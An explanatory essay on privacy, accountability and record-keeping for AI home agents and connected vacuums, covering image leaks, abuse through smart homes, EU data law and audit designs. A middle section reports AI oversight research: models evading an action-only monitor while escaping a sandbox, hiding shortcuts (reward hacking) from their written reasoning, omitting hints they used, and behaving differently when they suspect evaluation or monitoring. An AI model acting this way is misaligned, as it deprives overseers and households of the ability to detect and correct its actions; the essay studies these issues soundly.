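In 2020, workers in Venezuela labeled objects in pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba vacuum, to train its software. They shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The vacuum's maker, iRobot, had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a contractor that hired the workers. A reporter told the American radio program Marketplace that the picture of the woman came with a note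 to the labelers: "Don't tag this image, it's only here for your context."

iRobot replied that the pictures came from employees and paid testers who had signed consent forms, and not from customers. It ended its contract with Scale AI. Several testers said they had never understood that strangers would look at the pictures. The main form, about 1,300 words long, mentioned machine learning but not the people who do the labeling. It left the tester to clear the robot's path of anything sensitive, "including children". Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a privacy group, objected that the form made one person "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home".

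Customers' vacuums have been exposed too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the code that proved he owned it. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live video from their cameras. A label might have warned buyers about the weak server. If the vacuums had kept their video at home, the weakness would have exposed much less.

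### When the danger lives in the house

Storing the log at home doesn't protect people from somebody they live with. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke with 89 people, including survivors of abuse by a partner and professionals who help them. They found that many abusers need no technical skill. Abusers often know the password or set up the account, and they spy through the same menus as any other user. Security testing can't stop this, because the abuser logs in with valid credentials.

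In 2023, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues looked specifically at abuse through connected devices. They interviewed 20 people who had experienced it or knew of it secondhand, and collected 39 cases. Some abusers followed their partners with hidden trackers, and others harassed them through the thermostat or the lights. Victims struggled to prove what was happening, and those still living with the abuser could do little about it. Both studies recruited people who knew about abuse, so they describe how it works but not how common it is.

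A smart home's history of door openings and heating changes can help either partner in an abusive relationship. The abuser can use it to learn when his partner went out and who visited. If she can read it too, she might prove that he kept turning off the heating from his phone. Deleting the history would stop him from using it to watch her, but it would also destroy her evidence.

People who work in other people's homes face a similar imbalance. In a 2022 study, Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about home cameras. The workers' opinions depended heavily on whether employers had been open about the cameras and what they did with the footage. Few people can easily set conditions for an employer, and a nanny who objects to a camera may lose the job. In a British study from the same year, Slupska and colleagues held five workshops with 32 migrant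 domestic workers. The workers ranked monitoring by employers third among threats to their privacy and security, after government surveillance and after scams and harassment.

Most privacy rules for home products still give control to "the user", which in practice means the account holder. Under the Ring order, an "Authorized User" can consent to staff watching a recording. This means the main account holder or someone they have given access, so the nanny in the video has no say. In the plumber case, the account holder could see when the lodger came home every night, but the lodger could not find out why the door had opened at one o'clock.

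Giving rights over an entry to the people it is about would be fairer, but it causes problems when they have different interests. The entry for the open door concerns the resident who gave the instruction, the lodger who lost a laptop, and the plumber. Letting each of them delete it would allow anyone guilty to destroy the evidence, and a plumber who could read all of it would learn when the house is usually empty.

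### Ways to keep data at home

**Processing on the device** means that a speaker, robot or computer in the house processes the data, so the maker's servers never receive it. DJI now offers this on its newer vacuum, the Romo 2. According to Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, "Local Data Mode" stores and processes data on the robot, which can still navigate and avoid obstacles. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* explains that the setting cuts off the app's internet connection. Owners still depend partly on DJI because they have to log in (Keller, 2026, in *DJI Romo 2*). The vacuum makers Arlec and Roborock told the Australian consumer group Choice, for *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, that they keep maps of customers' homes on the robot.

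An assistant that plans a week of errands needs a much larger model than a vacuum that only has to recognize a sock, and makers usually run larger models on their own servers. In March 2025, shortly after announcing Alexa+, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo speakers turn speech into text without sending the audio to Amazon. The FCC's ban on new foreign robots may instead encourage processing in the home. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) summarizes an argument that robots will do more of their computing on site with small, specialized models, but notes that nobody has offered figures to show this happening.

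**Short retention** limits the damage from any one leak. An agent that takes 300 actions a day and keeps entries for 10 days holds 3,000 of them at any time. If it kept them for 18 months, Google's default for spoken requests, it would hold about 164,000. A household could set different periods for different records, such as a day for camera images and three months for lock commands, because a command reveals less than a picture and is more likely to matter in a dispute.

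**Separate views** let each person see what concerns them. Here is how the software might divide the entry for the open door:

| Person | What the person can see |
|---|---|
| Resident who gave the instruction | The whole entry, including the plumber's email |
| Lodger | The agent opened the front door at 13:00, after an outside message changed the time |
| Plumber | The agent recorded the visit and will delete the entry in three months |
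| Insurer | Nothing, until a resident releases the entry |

Some evidence suggests that people want such distinctions. In a 2018 survey of 425 people by He and colleagues, the access people would grant depended on the function and their relationship with the other person, not just on the device. But when Zeng and Roesner gave seven households a prototype app with access controls for a month in 2019, the families mostly relied on trust instead. Those families got along. In a home where the person who runs the system is the abuser, separate views protect nobody unless the software encrypts each person's entries with that person's own key.

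The IoT Databox, which Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues described in 2018, is a small computer that collects data from devices throughout the home. A company that wants to use the data has to send an app to the box, along with a statement of which data the app will read, for what purpose, and what it will send out. If the householder agrees, the app does its calculations inside the box and only the stated result leaves.

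An insurer's app could check whether a home agent had unlocked the door while the house was empty. It would send back only "yes, at 13:00" and leave the rest of the day's log where it was. The design suits precise questions like this one, but works less well for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. Someone also still has to hold the administrator's password to the box.

### The EU's right to device data

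Households can already demand some of the data that makers hold. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, requires manufacturers of connected devices and providers of related services to share data with users on request, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. Users can also have the data sent to someone else, such as a repairer or an insurer. Amazon, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet can't receive data this way, because the EU classes them as "gatekeepers" with too much market power.

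The act covers voice assistants only when they interact with a connected product, so it should cover Alexa's data about an unlock command but not a conversation about a recipe. It excludes conclusions that a company derives from the data with its own complex software. An owner could probably obtain the time of the command and the lock's response. The agent's reason for choosing one o'clock may be an excluded conclusion, which would give the maker an argument for withholding it.

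Since September 12, 2026, makers have also had to design new products so that users can access the data directly, where relevant and technically feasible. Sellers must tell buyers before the sale whether the product stores its data on the device or on a server, and for how long. This should gradually answer some of the retention questions that today's help pages leave open. Most small companies are exempt, and nobody can use the act to obtain an entry that the maker has already deleted.

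The act's definition of "user" raises the account holder problem again. A user is somebody who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives the service that goes with it. A lodger might qualify if the rental agreement includes the lock, but a cleaner almost certainly wouldn't. The recitals ask makers to allow separate accounts for products that several people typically use. If a user asks for data about somebody else, the company may hand it over only if data protection law permits it, which could stop a landlord from collecting data about a tenant's movements.

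People who aren't users can use the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which lets anyone request data about themselves. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a patient could use this right to get his medical records even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist, so the lodger wouldn't need to hide the reason for asking. But the GDPR doesn't cover purely household activities, so the lodger could use it to request data from Amazon but probably not from a resident who keeps the log in Home Assistant. Moving the record into the home can therefore leave the lodger with fewer rights to it.

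The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would amend both laws. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, reads the proposal as preserving the basic right to product data. But the proposal would give companies more grounds to withhold trade secrets, and let them refuse GDPR requests that people abuse for purposes other than data protection. A maker might claim that the lodger's request is abusive in this way. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the package and warns that "simplification" could disguise a shift of power away from users.

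The member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the position as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. However, the states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which is more protective than Rudl's headline suggests. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules remain in force.

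### Agents that owe their users loyalty

Keeping data at home doesn't help much if the agent uses it against the household. An agent that knows a family is out of milk can order the cheapest carton or the one that earns its maker the most. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, propose a legal duty to put the user first, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It would fall on the companies that develop and operate the agent, because software has no assets and can't be sued. They would have to:

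- disclose commissions and other business ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

The brief aims first at health care and finance, where such duties already exist. Its main example of a conflict of interest, however, comes from online shopping. Amazon's shopping agents can buy from other companies' websites, but users don't learn how the agents weigh Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

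To check that an agent was loyal, an auditor would need to know which options it considered, what each would have earned the maker, what the user had authorized, and where the data went afterwards. Most home assistants now keep a shorter record than that, so this kind of audit conflicts with the call to record less. Splitting the record would partly resolve the conflict. The maker can store the commissions and ranking rules and show them to a regulator, since they are facts about the company, while the shopping list and the rejected options stay with the household.

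Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that lawsuits alone would enforce the duty, because users can't see most breaches and lose little from each. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorized actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions. Such reports would cover the unwanted plane ticket and perhaps the open door, both of which current product safety reporting mostly misses.

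They also want agents to carry credentials that last for only one task and that the user can revoke immediately. A resident could give the agent a credential that opens the front door only between 14:45 and 15:30. The lock would have refused that credential at 13:00. This works only if the agent can't extend the credential itself after reading instructions in an email. Short-lived credentials also reveal less than a permanent identifier, which would let a company follow the same household's agent from one service to the next. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, so far only a discussion draft, would have federal standards-setters develop credentials of this kind.

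Consumer Reports has been working on similar ideas with Stanford researchers. *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes the first of two workshops, where people from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Visa and other companies discussed traceable actions and permissions that consumers can easily withdraw. They also worried about "permission fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they approve everything. *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* reports that the second workshop produced plans for a common way to authorize agents, methods for evaluating whether agents follow a user's preferences, and tools for moving data to a different agent. These are only commitments, and some of the participating companies profit from practices that a duty of loyalty would forbid. But the standards are more likely to work in real products because companies that build agents took part.

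### Deleted records and sealed copies

Critics of household control object that the records will be gone when somebody needs them. A family may not notice a theft until the log entry has expired. A resident who left a safeguard off can wipe the log before a lodger asks to see it, and a fire can destroy the computer that holds the evidence of what started it. Companies lose and delete records too, but a family has no compliance department and is under no court order to keep them.

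Supporters can reply that the home computer could encrypt the day's log every night and send a copy to an outside keeper, such as an insurer or a storage company, that can't read it. If a resident later deletes or changes the original, the keeper still has that night's copy. The keeper could also receive the checkpoints from a tamper-evident log such as the one in Zhang's *Right to History*.

Everything then depends on who has the key. If only the account holder does, the account holder can refuse to open the copy. A technique called secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this by splitting the key so that, for example, any two of three people can rebuild it together. Suppose the key K is 7. The software picks a second number a at random, say 5, and gives person x the share K + a·x:

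| Person | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the account holder | 7 + 5·1 | 12 |
| 2, the lodger | 7 + 5·2 | 17 |
| 3, a lawyer | 7 + 5·3 | 22 |

The lodger and the lawyer can see that their shares differ by 5 for one step, so they subtract two steps from 17 and get 7. The account holder can't stop them. One share alone is useless, because any key could have produced it with a different second number. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

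Sealed copies also carry risks. An abuser might force a partner to hand over her share, so in a home with two adults, an outsider who will ask questions before using it should hold at least one share. A court could order the holders to open the copy in a divorce. A woman who asks the agent for a shelter's address needs to be able to permanently erase that request. The household could limit the sealed copy to records of locks, payments, heating and a robot's physical contact with people, along with the instructions behind those actions. Everything else could then be deleted on schedule.

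A resident who doesn't want this arrangement could switch off the copying, as with the opt-out in the Cyber Resilience Act, so the software should notify everyone who holds a share when the nightly copies stop. The copies should expire after perhaps three months. But Europeans have three years to bring a product liability claim, so anyone with a share should be able to keep the entries from a particular day for longer. The lodger, for example, would want to keep those from the day of the burglary.

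## Where the views conflict and what the evidence shows

The lodger would like the lock's entries kept for months, while a supporter of household control would prefer that the agent never recorded most of them. Researchers have gathered evidence on this disagreement and on three others: whether anybody reads the records, whether a test result still holds after an update, and whether makers publish what they know when no law requires it. Much of the evidence comes from older devices or from agents outside the home, but on several points it favors one side.

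### What an on/off history gives away

Supporters of verifiable records and of event recorders want every lock and heating command logged. Supporters of household control reply that even a bare list of commands reveals a household's daily life, and research supports this.

Van Kasteren, Noulas and colleagues (2008), in *Accurate Activity Recognition in a Home Setting*, put 14 simple sensors in the apartment of a 26-year-old man who lived alone. Each sensor reported only that something had changed, such as a door opening or the toilet flushing. In 28 days they recorded 2,120 events. The man noted what he was doing, and the researchers used his notes to train statistical models, which they tested on days left out of the training data. The best model correctly identified what he was doing, such as sleeping, showering or being out, in 95.6% of the time periods. That figure makes the model look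 better than it was, because someone who lives alone spends most of the day asleep or out. When every activity was counted equally, the best result was 79.4%.

Other researchers inferred household routines without notes. For *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham and colleagues recorded the total electricity use of three homes every second for two months. The total changes abruptly when an appliance switches on or off, and ordinary statistical methods could use those changes to infer when people slept, ate and went out. For *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster looked only at the encrypted internet traffic of four home devices. They couldn't read the messages, but they could see that a sleep monitor sent more data when its user went to bed and got up. A family that keeps its log at home could therefore still reveal part of its routine to its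 internet provider if the devices report to a server.

The evidence covers only one man, three homes and four devices. A home agent's record may also contain fewer events than 14 sensors produce, although it adds the words of the instruction, such as "let the nurse in".

Short retention, the usual remedy, protects rare events, such as a visitor staying the night, far better than it protects routines. If a resident leaves for work at about the same time each day, with a standard deviation of ten minutes, Home Assistant's default retention of ten days covers about seven departures. Those seven are enough to estimate the usual time to within about nine minutes at 95% confidence (2.45 × 10 / √7). Keeping entries for 18 months would narrow that to about one minute, but a burglar doesn't need such precision, so ten days of entries reveal the routine nearly as well. Restricting access to the record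 therefore protects routines more than shortening retention does.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can reveal much more than a list of commands. While deciding when to open the door, a model might copy into its trace the plumber's email, a calendar entry for a hospital appointment and a note that the lodger works nights. Supporters of verifiable records disagree about whether to keep this text. Under the Singapore guidance, developers should log reasoning, while "Auditable Agents" focuses on actions.

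The case for traces comes from research on monitoring, in which a second AI system typically checks what an agent does and writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that overseers have a chance to spot an intention to misbehave when models reason in human language, though this method is imperfect and may be fragile. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presents a May 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which interviewed 25 experts. The report counts investigating incidents afterwards as part of oversight, and this is the use that matters to a family trying to find out why its door was open.

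In December AISI published results from its own tests of new models, concluding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. One of its experiments suggests why. Researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor noticeably more often than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A record of actions alone might miss the same kind of behavior in a home.

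But the same research also shows traces becoming less useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that take up to about six minutes. Deciding to move an unlocking from three o'clock to one because of an email takes a person a few seconds. A model that can do competition mathematics without written working would not need to write that step down, so the trace could omit the reasoning an investigator needs.

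Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although 凤凰网 reports that they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to omit the content and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

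OpenAI expects this to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured monitorability indirectly by testing how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect, but they suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

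A trace that isn't blank can also mislead. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models a question with a hint to the answer and checked whether those that used the hint mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date. But researchers could use the same method to test whether a home agent's stated reason is the real one, by planting the email that changes the appointment and checking whether the trace mentions it.

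An accident at Google shows how a maker could make a model's reasoning traces less reliable. In a small training run that didn't form part of any production model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (satisfying the grader without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which makes the penalty the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan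 and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A maker of home agents might apply the same pressure on purpose. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court could order it to hand over a trace containing the sentence "nobody is home, but I'll unlock anyway". Training the agent not to write such sentences would help the maker in court but, if Google's result carries over, would leave the agent just as likely to unlock the door. Requiring companies to log traces that can be used against them therefore risks making those traces less reliable as evidence, unless the law also stops companies from training models to write innocent-looking traces.

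On this evidence, a trace can suggest where to investigate but is weak proof of what happened. In the plumber case, the email, its sender and the time of the change explain most of what went wrong, and all three belong in the action record. It would be reasonable to encrypt traces and delete them after a few days unless somebody reports a problem.

An experiment could show whether action records alone are enough for investigators. The RoboTIPS researchers have already staged accidents for investigators to solve. A similar study could stage 40 incidents with home agents and give half the investigators only the action records, and the other half the traces as well. If the traces raised the share of correctly identified causes from 60% to 85%, keeping them would justify a considerable loss of privacy, but a rise from 80% to 82% would not be enough reason to keep them. To measure the loss of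 privacy, the same investigators could try to guess the residents' bedtimes, visitors and illnesses from each set of records.

### Whether anybody reads the history

Supporters of verifiable records expect residents to look at what their agent did, and supporters of household control expect them to decide which records to keep. People who favor liability or laboratory testing doubt that residents will do either, and would leave the work to courts and experts.

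Surveys of smart speaker owners mostly support the doubters. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, using recordings picked at random from each owner's account to keep the answers concrete. Almost half didn't know that the companies stored recordings permanently and that owners could review them. Only a quarter said they had reviewed any, and very few had ever deleted one. The owners considered permanent storage unsatisfactory and were especially protective of recordings of children and guests.

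Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub had found much the same in *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), a diary and interview study of 17 smart speaker users. They rarely used the privacy controls, which didn't fit their needs well. Amazon and Google have since added automatic deletion, so owners now have even less reason to open the list of recordings.

In a later study, *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) showed 153 people their own records in My Activity, Google's page for reviewing what it has stored. The volume and detail surprised many of them. Yet afterwards they were less worried about data collection and saw more benefit in it, and only 25% said they would change a setting or their behavior. This is a problem for supporters of household control, because a history page may make people trust the company more without leading them to use the control it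 offers.

All three studies predate today's agents, which produce much longer records. If an agent takes 300 actions a day, its owner would need 25 minutes a day to read the log at five seconds an entry, and hardly anybody will do that. A weekly summary of exceptions only, such as a door that opened earlier than planned, might take a minute to read, but the family would have to trust whoever writes it.

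But the surveys asked about everyday habits, and a record can be useful even to people who never read it in ordinary weeks. The SmartThings user who wanted three-month-old lock entries had one particular visit in mind. How often other owners open their histories doesn't matter to someone in that position. Makers should worry more about the almost half who didn't know that a history existed, because those people might not think of looking even after a burglary.

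The evidence weighs against the idea that residents will prevent harm by checking a ledger, but it shows little about whether the ledger would help a later inquiry. The two uses also need different designs. To prevent harm, the agent has to send an alert while somebody can still act on it. For a later inquiry, it has to keep the entry long enough and tell people the entry exists, perhaps on the page where they report a problem.

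Amazon and Google could settle much of this by publishing two figures they already have or could easily collect: the share of households that open the history in a normal month, and the share that do so within a week of reporting an issue. Outside researchers could learn more from an experiment in which volunteers' agents make a few harmless mistakes, such as heating the hall to 21 degrees instead of 20, and the researchers count how many families notice. They would need about 150 households with weekly summaries and 150 without to have the usual 80% chance of finding a difference if the detection rates were 40% and 25%.

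### Whether a passed test stays passed

A certificate describes a product as it was when the laboratory tested it. Supporters of independent testing think this is enough for a home agent, as it is for a toaster. Supporters of event recorders and verifiable records reply that the maker keeps changing an agent after the test.

Google finished moving Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026 and opened early access for outside agents in September. Either change can affect how a home's heating behaves. Certification is slower. UL Solutions announced its first certificates for AI decisions about five months after it published the criteria. A home assistant certified at that pace might be running a different model by the time its certificate arrived.

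Supporters of testing reply, fairly, that updates also repair products. Google's May update, for example, fixed a bug that confused AM and PM in alarms. If every update cancelled the certificate, Google would have a reason to leave such a bug unfixed until the next round of tests.

New tests can also reveal problems that a product had all along. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, better than any of the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet, so even an accurate certificate from that time could have missed it. Google moved homes to Gemini 3.1, though not necessarily to the Pro version.

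An agent's inconsistency is a problem even if nobody changes its software. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 500 household requests, and the agent handles 97% of them correctly on a single try. If the laboratory then repeats each request several times in slightly different words, and counts it as passed only if the agent is right every time, the score falls to 86%.

The two scores differ because the agent's failures are spread over many requests. It fails at least once on about one request in seven, although it gets those requests right on most tries. If it had failed on the same 3% of requests every time, the scores would have been equal.

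Unpredictable errors are harder for a family to live with than predictable ones. Two hypothetical agents might each handle 97% of requests correctly. One always fails when a booking runs past midnight, so the family soon learns to set those bookings by hand. The other fails occasionally on any request, and nobody can predict which. A laboratory that tried each request once would give both agents the same score. If the second agent mishandles a particular request, such as "let the carer in at three", one time in seven, a single trial would miss the fault 86% of the time. The laboratory would have to repeat the request 20 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail, since (6/7)²⁰ is just under 5%. It would also have to vary the wording, because the carer's clients won't all phrase the request the same way.

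Small error rates also add up over time. If an agent handles one important request a day and gets 97% of them right, it has a 40% chance of going a month without a mistake. Even at 99.9%, about three families in ten would see at least one mistake in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the request. Playing the wrong song does no harm, but a family would also want a PIN required to unlock the door, however accurate the agent is.

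Agents may also behave differently in a laboratory. According to AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes changed their behavior depending on whether somebody was monitoring them. An agent would find it harder to recognize a test in a volunteer's real kitchen than one in an empty simulated house.

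A certifier could find out within a year how long its test results remain valid. It would buy several speakers in shops, let them update as usual, and run the same 1,000 secret tasks on them every month, 20 times each. It would then publish the number of tasks that the speakers passed in January but failed later. If almost no tasks fell into this group, an annual certificate would be enough. If an update broke even a few door or heating tasks, the certificate should cover only the software version the laboratory tested, and the maker should have to rerun those tasks before each major update.

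### What makers publish when no law requires it

Supporters of voluntary labels think competition and publicity will get makers to disclose how their agents behave, while supporters of compulsory accident reports think makers will withhold the most useful facts. The best evidence on this comes from a study of general-purpose agents rather than home devices.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public can learn about the most important AI agents. They started with 95 candidates, found with the help of language models and checked against other lists, and selected 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings and handle varied tasks. It also needed a large audience or a major company behind it, and ordinary people had to be able to use it without programming. The final list has 12 chat assistants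 with tools (such as Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 that automate office work.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as who is responsible for it, what it can do, how users can stop it and how its developer tested it. The same researcher filled in a given field for all 30 agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public information up to December 31, 2025, and did not test the agents. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and only four of a possible 30 replies contained substantive comments.

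| What the public record showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just on its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
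| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |

The three agents with documented outside testing, Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, came from just two companies. Eight of the 45 fields dealt with safety, and Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Chat assistants had the fewest gaps (44%), followed by browser agents (60%) and office agents (66%). The browser agents are a worry because they also act most independently. Perplexity's Comet works by itself once the user has given it a task, and the researchers found no outside testing or safety evaluation of the agent.

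According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any published safety evaluation of how they behave as agents. Developers wrote much more about what their products can do than about safety.

These figures don't cover speakers, locks or robots, and Amazon or a lock maker might disclose more or less than the developers in the index. The figures are more relevant to households that connect a general-purpose agent to their home, because the index includes some agents they might choose. Claude Code, which ran the sleep prototype in Home Assistant, was the only one with public information in all eight safety fields. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI and the agent Manus had information in only one. Two families with the same lock and connector could therefore know very different amounts about the agent that controls the lock.

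A blank entry also doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The company may have tested without publishing the results, or shared them with business customers under contract. But a family can't use results it never sees, so a blank entry is still a gap in disclosure.

Some companies publish unflattering results that no law specifically requires. Google described the training run in which its model hid more of its shortcuts, and OpenAI reported that its models will probably become harder to monitor. These reports mostly concern the underlying models, though. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, assesses the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A buyer who wants to know how often a speaker turns off the wrong heater needs tests of the finished product.

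Evidence from security is more relevant to the home, and it suggests that makers are more likely to disclose when disclosure takes little work. After Consumer Reports' first survey, several makers added a security contact, which takes little more than a web page and an inbox. No product yet carries the Cyber Trust Mark, which needs laboratories and agreed tests.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. They found that the documentation for half of the agents referred to a general safety framework, but only five agents came with any internal safety results. A law that required only a safety policy would probably produce more policies but little information about how agents behave. To get that information, lawmakers would have to require specific facts, such as how long each record is kept, which software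 version an outsider tested, and how often it failed.

Europe's Data Act could help test this in the home. It already makes sellers disclose where a connected product stores its data and for how long. A year from now, researchers could compare what the same company publishes about the same speaker in Germany and in the United States. If the American page also gives the retention periods, that would show that makers volunteer such facts once they have had to collect them. American buyers will probably need a law of their own if the page omits them.
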